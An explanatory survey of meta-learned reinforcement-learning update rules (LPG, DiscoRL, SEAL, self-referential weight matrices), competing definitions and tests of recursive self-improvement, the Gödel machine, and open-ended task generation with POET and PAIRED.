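$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\Big)\frac{d\theta}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \eta}$$

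The last term is the immediate effect of $\eta$ on the latest update. The product before it carries forward the effects of $\eta$ on all earlier updates and requires a lot of computation. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues drop this product and look only one update ahead. Liu and colleagues describe this as the usual practice for meta-gradients within a single lifetime, though they cite later work that does better by looking several updates ahead.

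Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games and reported the median score across games, where 100% is human performance. When games began from positions in human play, the baseline agent scored 144.4% with its original discount factor of 0.99, and learning $\gamma$ raised this to 233.2%. But changing the discount factor by hand to 0.995 raised the baseline to 211.9%. Against that stronger baseline, learning $\gamma$ gave 267.9% and learning both numbers gave 292.9%. In a second test, where games began with a random number of idle steps, the gain over the tuned baseline was smaller, from 257.1% to 287.6%. The method improves on careful tuning, but much of its advantage over the original agent could be had by changing the discount factor by hand.

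Changing the return during training also causes a problem, because a value function learned under one discount factor is wrong under another. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the current $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to the policy and value function as inputs. When they left out these inputs and learned only $\gamma$, the score fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the tuned baseline.

### Learning the objective

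Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are parameters in a hand-designed formula for the return. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaces the formula with a recurrent network. The network receives rewards, discounts and value estimates in reverse time order, so at each step it has already processed what happened later. Its output is the target that the agent learns from. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues keep the usual return but add a learned reward to the one from the environment.

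A learned objective only has to produce updates that lead to higher real returns, so it doesn't have to resemble the real objective. It might, for example, reward an agent for visiting new places. The designers still set the real reward, which the outer loop uses to evaluate the results, and the gradient step that updates the agent on the learned objective.

### Learning the whole rule

The methods so far rely on value functions, a concept people developed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an outer loop can develop such a concept itself. The agent outputs a policy and, for each state, a list $y$ of 30 numbers that sum to one. The researchers don't specify what these numbers should predict.

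The update rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network with parameters $\eta$ that reads the agent's experience backwards. At each step, it produces a number $\hat\pi$ and a target $\hat y$, and the agent moves its parameters in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\Vert\,\hat y)\big]$$

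In the first term, $\hat\pi$ replaces the return in REINFORCE and determines how much to raise or lower the action's probability. The second term moves the agent's predictions towards $\hat y$, and $\alpha_y$ controls how strongly. The predictions affect behaviour only if LPG learns to use them when it computes $\hat\pi$.

LPG receives rewards, the ends of episodes, the discount factor, the agent's predictions and the probability of the action taken. It doesn't receive the observation or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents with different observations and actions.

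Oh and colleagues meta-trained the rule in 15 toy environments. Most were small grids where an agent collects objects, and the rest were chains of states in which the first action determines a reward at the end. Many new agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same rule. The outer loop averaged their meta-gradients and changed the rule to increase their returns.

LPG outperformed A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of the training environments. The outer loop used ordinary policy gradients, so the discovered rule could be better than the kind of rule used to discover it. A variant with a conventional value function did much worse than LPG. Although the outer loop was not designed to produce a value function, it learned something similar. The 30 predictions contained enough information to recover ordinary value estimates, including estimates for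 discount factors other than the one in use.

The researchers then used LPG to train new agents on Atari games, which are much more complex than the grids. The agents beat human scores on 14 games, but A2C was still better overall. LPG's results improved as the number of training environments grew, and the delayed-reward chains helped in particular.

Much of the process remained manual. People designed the environments and the form of the update above, and chose the number of predictions. They also had to choose learning rates for new domains, and to add several penalty terms because meta-training was otherwise very unstable.

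### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) scaled this approach up and replaced the toy worlds with complex ones. In DiscoRL, its method, the meta-network again outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Some predictions have a preset meaning, such as the value of an action, while the outer loop determines what the others represent. A population of agents learns in different environments with one shared rule, and the outer loop updates that rule using their combined experience.

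One version of the rule, Disco57, was fitted to the 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it on those games achieved an interquartile mean score of 13.86, with human performance set at 1. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of a few extreme games. The agents outscored earlier hand-designed methods, including MuZero, a leading algorithm that plans with a learned model. Although the agents started from scratch, the rule had been fitted to the same games, so this result provides little evidence of how general the rule is.

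The tests on unfamiliar environments are more informative. Disco57 outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and matched the third-place entry in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a complex dungeon game. A second version, also trained on ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks, did better on several other benchmarks. More varied training environments therefore seem to produce a more general rule, as they did for LPG.

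The best rule emerged after about 600 million steps per Atari game, roughly the experience used in three ordinary training runs on the benchmark. That is little experience for a reusable algorithm, although the figure counts only the discovery run, not the research needed to make discovery work.

Oh and colleagues found that the learned predictions, unlike a standard value function, captured upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the policy would soon be. They conclude that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms in future, if these methods keep scaling with data and computing power. Humans still designed DiscoRL's outer loop and the form of its networks.

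### Why long inner loops are difficult

An update rule should be judged by the agent it eventually produces. Training that agent may take millions of updates, and differentiating through all of them requires too much memory. The stated objective of Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) is the return at the end of an agent's lifetime, but in practice Oh and colleagues differentiated through a short sliding window of updates.

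Besides the memory problem, gradients can explode or vanish, because the derivative above gains another factor of $(I + \partial f/\partial\theta)$ with each update. If every factor stretches some direction by 10%, a hundred updates multiply the derivative in that direction by almost 14,000. If every factor shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% is left. Exploding gradients cause erratic changes in the outer loop, while vanishing gradients keep it from learning much from the early updates.

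A short window keeps the product manageable but introduces truncation bias, because the outer loop favours rules that reduce the loss within the window. Suppose a parameter starts at distance 1 from the optimum of the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, each gradient has noise with variance 1, and the outer loop must choose one step size for the whole run.

| Step size | Expected squared distance after 1 step | After 100 steps |
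|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.017 |

An outer loop that evaluates only the first update will choose a step size of 0.5, the best value for that update. This reduces the error quickly, but noise then keeps pushing the parameter away from the optimum. The smaller step size barely reduces the error at first but ends up about 19 times better.

In this example, an outer loop that could keep adjusting the step size, as Xu and colleagues' method does with the discount factor, would avoid the problem by lowering the step size later. Such adjustment doesn't help when a rule's benefits come only after the window. For example, exploration may lower an agent's returns for thousands of updates before it leads to a better strategy, so a short window includes only the lower returns.

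Bootstrapped targets are one remedy. The agent makes $K$ updates and then continues for another $L$. The outer loop treats the later agent as a fixed target and adjusts the rule so that the agent after $K$ updates behaves more like it. The outer loop thus gets information from $K + L$ updates while differentiating through only the first $K$. But if the rule makes the agent worse during the extra $L$ updates, the outer loop can reinforce the mistake. Ending the extra updates with a step on the real objective reduces this risk.

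Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the inner loop altogether. They make $n$ randomly altered copies of the rule, train an agent with each, and move the rule towards the alterations that worked best:

$$\nabla_\eta F \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\eta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $F$ is the final performance of an agent trained with a given rule, $\epsilon_i$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ is the size of the alterations. The inner loop can be any length without increasing memory use. But each altered copy of the rule needs its own training run, and a rule with many parameters needs many copies for a reliable estimate. Evolved Policy Gradients, an earlier method that Oh and colleagues compare with theirs, found its rule this way.

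It is still unclear which approach is best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to "a severe lack of comparison" between them.

### Networks that rewrite their own weights

With LPG and DiscoRL, the update rule stays fixed while an agent learns. One could train another network to change the rule during learning, but that network's weights would either stay fixed or need yet another network to change them. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed ending this regress with a single network that modifies itself. It has special outputs that let it select any of its own weights by number, read it and change it.

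Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea more practical by changing many weights at once. An ordinary layer multiplies its input $x_t$ by a weight matrix to get an output $y_t$. In their design, the same multiplication also produces instructions for changing the matrix:

$$y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

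$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}\phi(q_t) - W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

The function $\phi$ turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to one, and $\otimes$ builds a matrix from two vectors. The key $k_t$ selects what to overwrite, the query $q_t$ retrieves a replacement, and $\sigma(\beta_t)$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the step size. If $\phi(k_t)$ is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the update changes just one column of the matrix. With a step size of 0.6, that column moves 60% of the way to its replacement.

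Because $W$ produces the key, query and step size, changing it can also affect how the layer makes later changes. Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix $W_0$. People fix the two equations and the rest of the architecture, including the vision layers in the experiments.

To find out whether self-modification helps, Irie and colleagues trained agents on six ProcGen games together and tested them on new levels:

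| Memory module | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| None | 16.4 |
| Self-referential design with self-modification removed | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet (fixed weights reprogram a second set) | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 20.0 |

Self-modification clearly improves on the same design without it. But DeltaNet, whose programming weights stay fixed, achieves most of the same improvement, and the gap between it and the self-referential matrix is smaller than the spread between individual results. The two scored about the same on standard image tasks. The self-referential matrix had a clearer advantage when the images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, reaching 53.3% accuracy on the photographs compared with DeltaNet's 50.4%. Being able to change how it adapts should help a model in this kind of situation.

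The ProcGen agents lost their changes at the end of each episode, so these experiments show adaptation within an episode but not lasting improvement. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the ability to self-improve and leave suitable tests to future work. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) used the same kind of matrix in a network meant to keep learning new tasks, and again trained only its initial weights by gradient descent.

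In November 2025, Google researchers presented *Nested Learning*, which combines self-modification with several speeds of learning. They treat a model as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own update frequency. On this view, an optimiser such as gradient descent with momentum is also a kind of memory, because it stores information about past gradients. Their model, Hope, combines a self-modifying component with a "continuum memory system", a series of layers, some updated often and others rarely. The fast layers can take in new information while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. The designers still choose the number of levels and how often each one updates.

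*Nested Learning* compares Hope with transformers and modern recurrent models on language modelling and long texts, and varies the number of memory levels to test whether extra levels help the model learn from its context. Google reports promising results in these areas and in continual learning. These results support the architecture as a whole more than the claim that self-modification caused the gains, since Hope differs from ordinary transformers in several ways. They also don't show that Hope gets better at improving itself over time.

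### SEAL: a language model that writes its own training data

A language model can influence its own learning without a special architecture by choosing the data for its next update. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that trains models to do this. Given new information, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on the self-edit. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write self-edits that improve its performance.

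In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, read a passage and wrote a list of its implications. After fine-tuning on the list, the model answered questions without access to the passage. For each of 50 passages, the researchers tried five self-edits, kept the best and trained the model to write more like it. They did this twice, with a new batch of passages the second time. The table shows accuracy on passages not used in this training, with the model updated either on each passage separately or on 200 passages together.

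| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning added 7.3 percentage points in the single-passage test. That made the small model's notes about as useful for its own training as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But asking the model before reinforcement learning to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%, more than SEAL achieved with the implications prompt. Reinforcement learning then raised the rewriting version to 55.6%, so it helped even with a better prompt. Most of that gain came in the first round, and the second added only 0.3 points.

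In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model had to solve visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It chose how to transform the examples into extra training data, and set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. These figures come from only 40 self-edits on eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a model of this size could solve them with suitable training. A single human-designed configuration solved all eight.

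SEAL uses only the updated model's performance and does not differentiate through fine-tuning, so it avoids exploding gradients and the memory that long inner loops require. But it has to fine-tune and test a model for every self-edit it tries. One round with 50 passages took 750 such runs and about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

SEAL's updates also interfere with one another. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of eight passages, updated it after each and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although the model never collapsed completely. Training did not discourage this forgetting because the reward depended only on the current passage. The researchers suggest penalising lost knowledge in the reward or restricting updates to reduce interference with existing knowledge.

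Training is also limited to passages that come with questions and known answers, which most text doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues propose letting the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage. The same model would then produce both the training data and the test used to decide which data to reward.

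## What makes self-improvement recursive

SEAL and DiscoRL both improve how a system learns, but each relies on a human-designed outer loop whose procedure stays the same throughout training. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, which varies across the surveys published in 2026.

### Four terms

We can split a self-improving system into an agent $s$, which does the tasks, and an improver $I$, which proposes changes. The two can overlap, as in an agent that edits its own code. Following *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), let $g(s, I)$ be the expected rise in the agent's score when $I$ works on $s$ with a fixed budget.

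Adaptation may vanish when the task ends, whereas self-improvement is a lasting gain that the system helped to produce. It is recursive if the changes also produce a better improver $I'$, one that achieves more from the same agent:

$$g(s, I') > g(s, I)$$

Recursive self-improvement accelerates if each improver's gain exceeds the previous improver's by a growing amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three successive improvers each start from the same agent and raise its score by 10, 18 and 22 points. Each improver is better than the last, but the gain grows by 8 points and then by only 4, so the process is recursive but doesn't accelerate. If the gains were 10, 18 and 30, they would grow by 8 points and then 12, and the process would accelerate.

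*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model's weights plus its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. A change to either counts as self-improvement only if the agent's own activity produced it and it outlives the task. By this standard, an RL² agent adapts but does not improve itself, because its learning disappears at the next reset. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improving" more loosely, to include models that spend extra computation on a hard question and are unchanged afterwards.

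### Where the surveys disagree

The loosest definition of recursion requires only a loop. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) count a system as recursive if it modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version for later tasks and modifications. They describe a growing ability to improve as the appeal of the idea, but don't require it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly includes AI that helps with AI research and so leads to better AI, which can help more. It describes "self" as only a structural term in this context.

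Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, also require a change to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. But an agent can edit its improver and make it worse. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, therefore look for a stronger capacity to produce later gains, which they say repeated optimisation doesn't establish. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the same idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in the 2000s. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a successor qualifies if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that produced it, or a larger improvement with the same resources.

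*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets the strictest requirement of these, which is that the improver, once improved, must also help produce its own next improvement.

Researchers also disagree about the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. It classes improvement against a fixed evaluator as "bounded self-refinement", and nearly all of the papers fall into that group. An agent could become much better at rewriting itself and still be bounded if its rewrites were selected with the same test throughout. The distinction is useful for safety, but progress is harder to measure when a system changes its own evaluator, because a rise in score from 70 to 80 may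 reflect a change in the evaluator more than an improvement in the system.

The looser definitions are closer to how researchers use the label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 90 experimental studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, and only 26 of them claim that the improver itself gets better. The narrower sense matters more for arguments about runaway progress, because there is no particular reason to expect faster gains if the improver never gets better.

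### Five hard cases

| Case | What improves | What does the improving | Does the improvement change the improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | The starting parameters | The outer loop's gradient steps | No |
| AlphaZero | A network that suggests moves and judges positions | Self-play, search and gradient descent | Partly, because the search uses the network |
| A fixed search over prompts | An agent's instructions | The search program | No |
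| A model that writes training code for its successor | The successor | The earlier model, with whoever runs and checks the training | Only if the successor takes over the job and does it better |
| A laboratory of people and models | Models, tools and human knowledge | The people and models together | Yes, though the people may account for much of it |

MAML's outer loop only moves the agent to a starting point where the inner loop's gradient step achieves more. The step itself is the same before and after meta-training. This is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement because the inner loop is a kind of improver and its results do get better. In the earlier example with two tasks and one parameter, a single step lowers the summed loss by about 3.4 from joint training's starting point and by about 12.9 from MAML's.

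AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, comes closer to recursion. Its network guides a search through moves, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains on the search's choices and on the results of games the program plays against itself. A better network improves the search, which produces better training data for the next network. The product therefore feeds back into the improver, though the search procedure, the training algorithm and the rules of the game stay fixed. AlphaZero easily satisfies Zhou and colleagues' definition. For Chen, Wang and Qu, it would be bounded, because the rules decide who wins.

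In GEPA, an optimiser reads an agent's successes and failures and proposes new instructions for it. If the optimiser never changes, it gets no better at proposing instructions, even as the agent improves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a fixed improver can still deliver gains that accumulate over many rounds and recur in independent runs. The optimiser can get better at proposing instructions if the search also rewrites the instructions that produce its proposals.

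When a model writes the training code for its successor, it is unclear what "self" refers to, since the successor is a separate model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursion doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself, and that seems right. The improvement is recursive if the successor is better at the work that produced it. A successor that is better at conversation but no better at writing training code doesn't meet this condition.

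Whether a laboratory's self-improvement is recursive depends on what counts as part of the system. If the whole laboratory counts, recursion is nothing new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. It is much harder to show for the models alone. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* excludes gains that come from an outside designer's growing expertise, which would rule out a laboratory whose models stay equally useful while its staff learn. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, illustrates the difficulty. It could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and pruned bad rules.

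The share of work that models do is also weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code as of May 2026, while people still largely chose which problems to work on. This figure measures participation, and it would be the same whether each generation of models made the next one easier or harder to build.

### The Gödel machine

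The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would be recursive by almost any definition. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that proposes rewrites and the part that proves theorems about them. It would run once, without resets, and try to maximise its total future reward.

The machine begins with an ordinary program for earning reward and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, formal statements that describe the machine's hardware and code, its reward and what it knows about its environment. The machine adopts a rewrite only after it has proved that

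$$\mathbb{E}[\text{future reward} \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{future reward} \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

Schmidhuber's claim of optimality rests on the right-hand side. Continuing to search leaves open the option of a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that making this change now is better than waiting for an alternative. The left-hand side covers everything the new version will do, including its later rewrites. Ren and colleagues, whose co-authors include Schmidhuber, stress this point. If a rewrite brought quick rewards but damaged the machine's ability to improve, the proof would have to account for the damage.

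The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that someone can state the goal formally. For the result to mean anything in practice, the axioms must also be true. The machine must then find a proof, and nothing guarantees that it will do so within its lifetime. If it finds none, it keeps running its first program, however poor. Some useful rewrites may have no proof at all, since Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorem's optimality therefore applies to the rewrites the machine makes and guarantees little about how well it will perform.

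A language-model agent cannot realistically meet these conditions. Nobody can write axioms that describe the behaviour of billions of parameters, or future user requests, precisely enough to prove that a new prompt will help. It is far easier to test the old and new prompts on a hundred tasks. Schmidhuber had already taken an empirical approach in the 1990s, with a reinforcement-learning method that undid self-modifications if they did not lead to faster reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent agent that rewrites its own code, is named after the Gödel machine but uses benchmark tests instead of proofs.

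Testing makes self-improvement practical, but it gives up two things. One is certainty. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens if a loop tests $N$ proposals, none of which is any better than the original, and accepts each one that beats the highest score so far. With independent noise in the scores, the $i$-th score is the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted changes is

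$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

That comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals and 4.2 for 99. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 99 useless proposals will appear to gain about 5 points on average. Real errors are often correlated, so this is only a reference point, but it shows why the final score should come from tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

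The Gödel machine's proof also covers later self-modifications, whereas a benchmark score covers only the agent tested. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite work on self-modifying coding agents in which an agent's own score could diverge from the performance of its descendants, so choosing the agent with the best score may not mean choosing the one that is best at making improvements.

### The crossed test

One can test a new improver against the old one by giving each an identical copy of the same fresh agent and the same budget, then scoring the resulting agents on hidden tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old improver raises the agent's score from 20 to 30 points and the new one raises it from 20 to 38. If the difference holds up over repeated runs, the new improver is better, at least for this starting agent and these tasks.

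Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test. An ordinary run can't replace it, because the agent and the improver change together. Imagine a run in which the old improver raises a fresh agent from 20 to 30 and the new improver then raises the result from 30 to 38. Here are two invented worlds that fit this run equally well:

| Improver | Starting agent | Seen in the run? | Gain if the new improver is better | Gain if the two are equally good |
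|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Fresh, 20 points | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| New | Later, 30 points | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| New | Fresh, 20 points | No | 18 | 10 |
| Old | Later, 30 points | No | 4 | 8 |

The product score rises from 20 to 30 to 38 in both worlds. The gain may have fallen from 10 to 8 because the improver became worse or because the agent had less left to improve. Growing gains are just as ambiguous, because a fixed improver may reach an agent that is easier to improve, as MAML's gradient step does. Repeating the run doesn't help if it always pairs the same improvers with the same agents, because the two worlds differ only in the pairings the run leaves out.

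Improvers have to be compared on identical starting agents, because agents with equal scores can differ in how much they can improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example in which two agents both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. It also has to be clear which parts belong to the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) counts the update code, the improver's own parameters and its memory as parts of the improver, so they move with it into the test. A memory that contains pieces of solutions would make the comparison unfair. Budgets also need care, because the same number of proposals can take very different amounts of computation.

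Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four run a swap test with matched budgets. One of the four, MetaRSI, took two copies of a released system and improved one with its original improver and the other with an updated version. The first copy gained 4.9 points and the second gained 7.2. Another, STOP, found that its self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an agent their loop had discovered with one people had engineered. With three runs each, the agents finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result the researchers called inconclusive.

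A more common experiment compares a full run with one in which the improver stays fixed. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent that edits itself was tested on a set of software problems. Its average success was 1.7 percentage points lower with a GPT model and 2.9 lower with a DeepSeek model when the initial agent made all the edits than when each new version made the next round. This is decent evidence that letting the improver change helps. However, the two runs soon work on different agents, so the result doesn't show that a later improver would do better than an earlier one if both started from the same agent.

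A clear win in the swap test doesn't show what made the improver better. For example, DiscoRL's later update rules could beat its early ones on identical fresh agents, even though a fixed outer loop produced them all. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore adds a comparison in which the improver revises itself twice from the same new records, once with what it has learned and once with that knowledge frozen. If the first revision produces a better improver than both the second revision and the improver it started from, the system's own progress has contributed to its next improvement.

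To show that self-improvement is accelerating, researchers need to run a series of swap tests and report the total resources used. Wu, Wen and colleagues conclude that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

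## Generating new tasks without end

A self-improving agent can keep improving only if it has tasks it has not yet mastered. Once the cheetah agent adapts perfectly to every target speed between 0 and 2, its return after adaptation cannot rise any further, so the meta-gradient is zero. More meta-training will not teach it to run at 3.0, let alone to climb stairs. An obvious response is to have the system generate new tasks too.

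Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, made task generation part of a larger programme. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from scratch and learn as much as possible automatically until it produced general AI. The programme has three "pillars": learning the architecture of neural networks, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which learning happens. Update rules such as LPG and DiscoRL belong to the second pillar. Clune lists MAML among the many building blocks that such an algorithm might one day discover.

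Clune gives two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is the history of computer vision. Researchers began by programming whole systems by hand, then combined hand-designed features with learned classifiers, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything. Clune expects the design of machine-learning systems to shift from hand-built to learned in the same way. The second is that evolution has already produced human intelligence from simple beginnings, though it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and nobody knows how much of that a better algorithm could save. The historical argument is weaker for the third pillar, generating environments, than for the other two, because there is no obvious way to test a generator of environments as there is for an image classifier. Clune calls this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

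### Novel and learnable

A program that prints random mazes forever also generates tasks without end, so "open-ended" has to mean something more. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it from the point of view of an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to game-playing policies. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts a later artifact $T$ with an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

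$$\text{Novel: } \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable: } \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The first condition means that, however much the observer has seen, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

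A television that shows random noise fails the test. Once the observer has learned the overall statistics of the noise, every picture is exactly as unpredictable as the last, so nothing is novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

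A system that learns a single fixed game can count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and treat its successive policies during training as the artifacts it produces. The policies win with moves that professionals would rarely play, and people who study them get better at playing against AlphaGo, but further training produces policies that beat those people too. This can't continue forever, since Go has a finite number of positions. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon, which a game as small as noughts and crosses would reach almost at once. AlphaGo is also not general, despite being open-ended in this sense, because more training on Go would never lead to a new medicine. Large models trained on a fixed dataset are general, but an observer who can model the dataset will eventually stop being surprised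 by their output, so they are not open-ended.

The definition requires prediction errors to keep rising but sets no minimum increase, so errors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1 would count as novelty forever. Unlike the definition that Chen, Wang and Qu use, it also allows a fixed evaluator, such as the rules of Go.

### POET: courses and walkers that develop together

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training agents to complete them. It starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

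1. When an agent does well enough on its course, POET makes altered copies of the course, for example with taller stumps, wider gaps or rougher ground. It keeps a copy only if the agent that will start on it scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to the most novel copies.
2. Each agent trains on its own course by evolution strategies.
3. At intervals, POET tries agents on one another's courses, and an agent that beats the current occupant replaces it.

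Wang and colleagues took three of the courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents on them directly. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counts as solving a course. Agents lose 100 points for falling, so these agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still. A gradual curriculum from flat ground to the target course often worked for the easier courses but fell well short of solving the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET had used.

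The transfers in step 3 explain much of the difference. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on bent knees. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, which it had to stand up to get over. POET later moved the upright agent back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The kneeling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of further training. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved no courses in the hardest of their three categories.

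These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the target courses from those it had already solved. POET can't be directed to solve a chosen course, and Wang and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee reaching one. The experiments are good evidence that an indirect route can produce skills that direct training misses, but weaker evidence that POET is the way to solve any particular problem.

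### PAIRED: paying for regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 are numbers that somebody had to choose. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced them with a learned judgement of difficulty. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same tasks, and the adversary designs the tasks. In a navigation problem, for instance, the adversary places the walls, the goal and the starting point. Write $U_A(e)$ for the antagonist's return in an environment $e$ and $U_P(e)$ for the protagonist's. The adversary's reward is the gap between them, which serves as an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

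$$\text{regret}(e) = U_A(e) - U_P(e)$$

The antagonist's reward is the same quantity, and the protagonist's is its negative.

An older approach, minimax training, rewards the adversary simply for making the protagonist do badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal is worth 1 minus 0.01 for every step taken, and failing is worth 0:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | PAIRED adversary earns | Minimax adversary earns |
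|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls block the goal completely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents arrive in 20 steps | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, in 30 steps | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, in 60 steps | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

A minimax adversary's highest possible reward is 0, and it gets that every time it builds an impossible maze. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails too, or for an easy maze that both agents can solve. Its best choice is the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

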